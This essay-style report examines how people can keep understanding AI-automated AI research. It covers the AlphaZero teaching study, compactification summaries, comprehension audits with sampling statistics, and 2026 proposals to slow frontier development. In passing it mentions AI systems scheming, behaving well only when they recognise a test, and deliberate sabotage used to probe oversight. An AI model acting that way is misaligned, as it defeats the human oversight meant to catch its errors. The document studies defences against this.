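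Automation widens this gap when it leaves fewer people to check more work. It can also narrow the gap, because it frees researchers' time and AI agents record their work much more fully than people do. Even when a company has staff who could understand a result, it may not give them the time. People therefore need ways to learn difficult results, some check that they have learned them, and perhaps a slower pace of new results.

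### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became far stronger than any person, so its play may rely on chess knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find some of this knowledge and teach it to people. They argue that people should ask AI systems to teach them the principles behind the systems' decisions. For example, if a program diagnoses cancer better than doctors, doctors who learned its reasoning might apply it to other problems.

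The researchers first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in its training. The researchers then searched the network's activations for simple patterns that accompanied a plan, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Finally, they turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

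Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table gives the scores, converted from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
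|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 25% to 46%. In one early puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance that would weaken the defences around the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four.

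The results are encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group that attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the grandmasters may have improved only because the second set was easier. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. Another found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about giving up material for space, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another AI system could not learn, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

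Researchers could run a similar test on AI research by asking experts to predict the results of some experiments, having an AI system teach them the principle it had found, and then asking them to predict the results of new experiments. If their predictions improved, they would have learned something useful. But people can also learn a teacher's mistakes. The grandmasters scored points for agreeing with AlphaZero, and they could later test its ideas in games. Experts who learned to agree with an AI system about whether its successor was scheming would have no comparable way to find out whether the system was right.

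Teaching of this kind helps people understand difficult research, but does little to help them keep up with the volume of it. Some of the world's best chess players needed hours to study a handful of concepts. Schut and colleagues chose such players partly because they might be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from it.

### Condensing a body of research

To reduce the volume without relying on an AI system to choose which papers people read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest a method they call compactification. An AI system would periodically write a few new papers to convey as much as possible of the findings from a large body of research. A second AI system would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. More accurate predictions would give the papers a higher score, and developers could train the first system to raise that score.

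Suppose a thousand studies each answer a yes-or-no question. The second system gets 600 answers right from the questions alone, and 900 after reading three new papers. The papers supplied 300 of the 400 answers it was missing, or 75%. An expert could read the three papers in a few days, then check the score by trying to predict the results of 20 of the original studies, chosen at random.

Compactification would reward an AI system for finding principles that cover many results. It might also help with the problem of ten papers that share an assumption. Training would encourage the system to state the assumption in its summary, because that would help the reader predict all ten conclusions. But the summary would earn the same score if the assumption were false, because the score measures how well the summary helps the reader predict the studies' conclusions, not whether those conclusions are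 right.

Exceptions also have little effect on an average score. If one study in the thousand found that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, leaving it out would lower the system's score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. For a safety assessment, that study might matter more than the other 999. Developers could give such studies extra weight, but someone would first have to identify them.

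The two AI systems might also understand each other in ways that people could not. If they were copies of one model, the summary could rely on concepts that both had but no human reader did. Using a weaker model as the reader would reduce this risk, much as training with a small verifier made honest solutions easier for people to check. Using people as the readers would be safer still, but too slow for most of the training. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification as an idea for future research and do not report testing it.

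### Examining the people responsible

Teaching and summaries can help people understand research, but someone who approves AI-written work may not have used them. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would directly test whether that person understands the work. The audits would examine contributions, which are units of research that change a company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new training method. A contribution might involve hundreds of AI agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted its results would answer for all of it.

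The auditors would preferably be outsiders with as much technical skill as the company's own researchers and long-term access to its code, plans and records. They would choose some contributions for their importance or because of warning signs, such as little human review, and others at random. They would study each contribution and prepare questions before telling the people responsible that it had been chosen. If they found good evidence that people had understood a contribution, they could drop it and record why, unless they had chosen it at random.

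The people responsible would then have to attend a meeting at short notice, leaving them little time to learn what they should already have known. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. They would explain why they designed the work as they did, how it could fail and what they changed along the way. They could use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They would also have to disclose anything they had learned since finishing the work, because the auditors would grade them on what they understood when they approved it.

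The auditors could give one of three grades:

- The contribution passes if, for every important aspect, at least one person on the team can answer adequately.
- It passes conditionally if the gaps concern a less critical part, and the team then has a deadline for filling them.
- It fails if there is a single critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part.

The grade would depend on whether the team understood what it had done, not on whether the research was good, so a team could pass even after making a scientific mistake. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional cases. In one, a team describes the overall design well but fails when a follow-up question exposes a gap. In the other, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it can explain the shortcut and what it put off.

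After a failed audit, the company would pause the contribution and the release of any system that depended on it, even for internal use. The pause would last until the auditors verified that the team had filled the gaps. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would remain during the appeal. No individual would face discipline for a failed audit, because people who feared punishment would have more reason to hide what they didn't understand.

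People might read more carefully if they expect an audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more often and relied on it less.

### How many audits a company would need

If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, and auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

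1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 25%, the chance of at least one failure in 17 audits is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99.2%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for several other cases.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
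| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hardly depend on how much research the company does. Seventeen audits are about as informative for a company with 20,000 contributions a quarter as for one with 200, so auditors could keep up with a volume of work that nobody could read in full. The company's researchers would still have to understand everything they approved, and the audits would only reveal whether they did.

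The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every gap they come across. If they recognised only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 15%, and they would need 29 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but failures may cluster in a few teams, so auditors would need to sample across the whole company.

Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. If auditors found one failure in 17 audits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 29%. If only 1% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would have a 16% chance of finding one. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous contribution that nobody understands, which auditors would have to find mostly through warning signs.

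No company has yet tried a pilot, but Bodkin and colleagues estimate that one with 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours. Company staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting time to train the auditors and give them access. Two auditors would grade each contribution separately, and the pilot would aim for at least 90% agreement between them. Even with good agreement, a pilot that found no gaps in the staff's understanding could mean either that there were none or that the audits could not detect them.

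### Rehearsed answers

The people responsible for a contribution might study just enough to get through the meeting. Auditors can make this harder by giving short notice, asking follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer would not cover, and comparing the answers with notes and decisions recorded at the time. But AI systems are becoming better tutors, so a researcher may be able to learn in two days what used to take two weeks, and the notes are weaker evidence of understanding if an AI system wrote them.

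Cramming does some good, since the researcher understands the work by the time of the meeting. The greater worry is that she may have learned a false explanation. Suppose an AI system invents a training method and gives a clear but wrong explanation of why it works. The researcher learns this explanation, and the auditor prepares with help from the same system, as the rules allow. They agree with each other, and the contribution passes. The audit has shown that two people understood what the AI system told them, just as most of the field understood the first explanation of batch normalisation.

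Auditors could reduce this risk by preparing without the system that did the research, or by asking the team to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Without such a check, an audit is better evidence that people know what an AI system did than that they can judge whether it was right.

### Thresholds and metrics

The audits build on the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which Lin and others proposed in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues describe this as a minimum level of human understanding, below which the people overseeing the work still approve it but can no longer judge it. Lin and others recommend regularly testing people's understanding without AI help, and say the institution should take corrective action if people fall below the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues regard this as a general principle that needs a procedure. Their audits specify who examines whom, what counts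 as adequate understanding, and what the company must stop doing if people fall short.

Companies could also monitor oversight continuously with metrics like those Chan and colleagues propose. A list of what AI systems have permission to do is one of the easiest to start with. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI systems made more of the important decisions while people found more defects in AI-written work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest directing an AI system to sabotage some research and seeing whether the company's usual oversight catches the sabotage.

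Metrics can cover all of a company's research, whereas audits cover only a sample. But a metric doesn't determine what a company should do when the metric gets worse. Bodkin and colleagues criticise existing proposals because they don't set a level at which automation becomes excessive, and point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have attached no limits to the figures they publish. Such a level is hard to choose. One researcher Field and colleagues interviewed warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

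Some metrics could help auditors decide where to look. Bodkin and colleagues suggest analysing researchers' exchanges with AI agents to see how precisely they specify the work, how often they question it and how long they spend inspecting the output. A researcher who only asked for another attempt would be a good candidate for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics alone cannot show whether anyone understands the work.

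### Slowing the research down

People could also follow a larger share of the research if there were less of it. The August 2026 proposals by Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project include several ways for the US government to slow AI development. The proposals are meant to reduce existential risk, but some of the rules would also make the research easier to keep up with.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Another is to limit how companies use their computing power. For example, companies might have to spend at least 70% of it running existing models for customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety research is often hard to tell from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. This would discourage them from labeling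 capability research as safety research, because competitors could use what they published.

Publication would also let outside experts read the research, which would matter if companies increasingly kept their best AI systems to themselves. But experts would find the safety research hardest to judge, and a quarter of a company's computing power could still produce far more of it than they could read.

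A percentage limit also becomes looser as a company buys more chips. Suppose a company now uses half of its computing power to improve its models, and the rule cuts this tenfold, to 5%. If the company's total computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, that 5% would match the original amount in about two years. Lifland and others propose that the government measure progress and adjust the percentages. To keep research at a speed people could follow, the government would have to lower them repeatedly.

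A different rule would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the length of tasks models can do doubled every four months, a nine-month-old model could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model could. People would have nine months to study each model before it began to help build its successors, and the public would probably have access to it first. The rule would slow progress most if AI systems were accelerating their own development, and hardly at all if they were not, so people who doubt that acceleration would have less reason to oppose it. But companies could still run as many copies of an older model as they liked, so the rule would limit the volume of research less than its depth.

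Lifland and others would ideally replace these rules with a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with full access to each company would estimate the risk. This would let companies move faster where they could show it was safe, but the assessors would have to make the kind of overall judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to check.

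Slowing down also has support inside the industry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety is not enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was responding to the growing role of AI in building new AI systems and to the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

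Amodei does not want to stop training models. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement that also includes authoritarian countries. None of these measures requires people to understand the research. Comprehension audits would limit the pace more directly, because a company could go only as fast as its staff could explain what they were approving.

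### What companies have adopted

By December 2026, companies had gone furthest with Amodei's first step. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work, although evaluators with that much access could carry out comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that makes evidence of human understanding a condition for continuing AI development.

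Agreement on slowing down has been less specific. Elon Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities alone would give companies time to prepare for a model's release, but it would make the research no easier to follow, and fewer outsiders would see the results.

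More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had earlier signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The employees asked for the ability to slow development down, but the letter does not commit the companies to doing so.

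In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. He presents the principles as a minimum. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even the good practices it hopes they will copy are "woefully inadequate".

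The companies are moving towards working with less human involvement. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, "pushing toward" the fourth. In the fourth stage, Claude starts most of the agents and people monitor only the exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither stage includes any check that people understand the work.

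### Cost and competition

The audits would cost a large AI company very little. It would lose more from the time its researchers spent understanding their work well enough to pass. Suppose a researcher can direct AI agents through ten contributions a month, but needs a week to understand each one. She could approve only about four a month, and would have no time for anything else. Her company would get 60% fewer contributions from her than a competitor would get from a similar researcher who didn't have to understand them.

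Some of that loss would be intended, since without the audits the other six contributions would have gone ahead without anyone understanding them. But few companies will accept the loss if their competitors don't. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to push companies to weaken the audits, and consider outside mandates that bind all companies the strongest protection. The auditors would also need protection, because there are few leading AI companies, and auditors who depend on them for income or access may hesitate to fail them. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore prefer that companies could not choose their own auditors.

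The same problem arises between countries. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, which the Chinese newspaper Global Times described as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Lifland and others argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. That would reduce the disadvantage of a slowdown for the United States, but its lead could still shrink.

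### Research that nobody can learn

All these proposals assume that people could understand the research with enough help or time. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for very capable systems, whose safety might rest on concepts alien to people. The chess study is mild evidence against their view, since grandmasters seemed able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's unusual ideas. But chess has simple rules that every player knows, and the researchers had chosen concepts that seemed teachable. A slower pace would help if an idea took experts five years to learn, but not if they could never learn it.

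A comprehension audit would stop such research, because nobody could explain the design. But the audit's standard does not require people to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the AI industry generally understands. If AI systems did most of the research for ten years, the industry might understand much less of its own work, and auditors who kept comparing people with the rest of the industry would excuse more and more ignorance. They could prevent this by writing down the level of understanding required today and continuing to require it, even when no company could meet it.

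People would then have to decide whether to give up a method that worked but that nobody understood. They might choose a less effective method that experts could follow, just as a company might accept a slightly less accurate model because its errors were easier to catch. Lifland and others hope that a limit on risk would lead companies to agree on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. Companies could make a similar agreement to use only methods that people can understand, but each would have to trust the others not to secretly use more effective ones.
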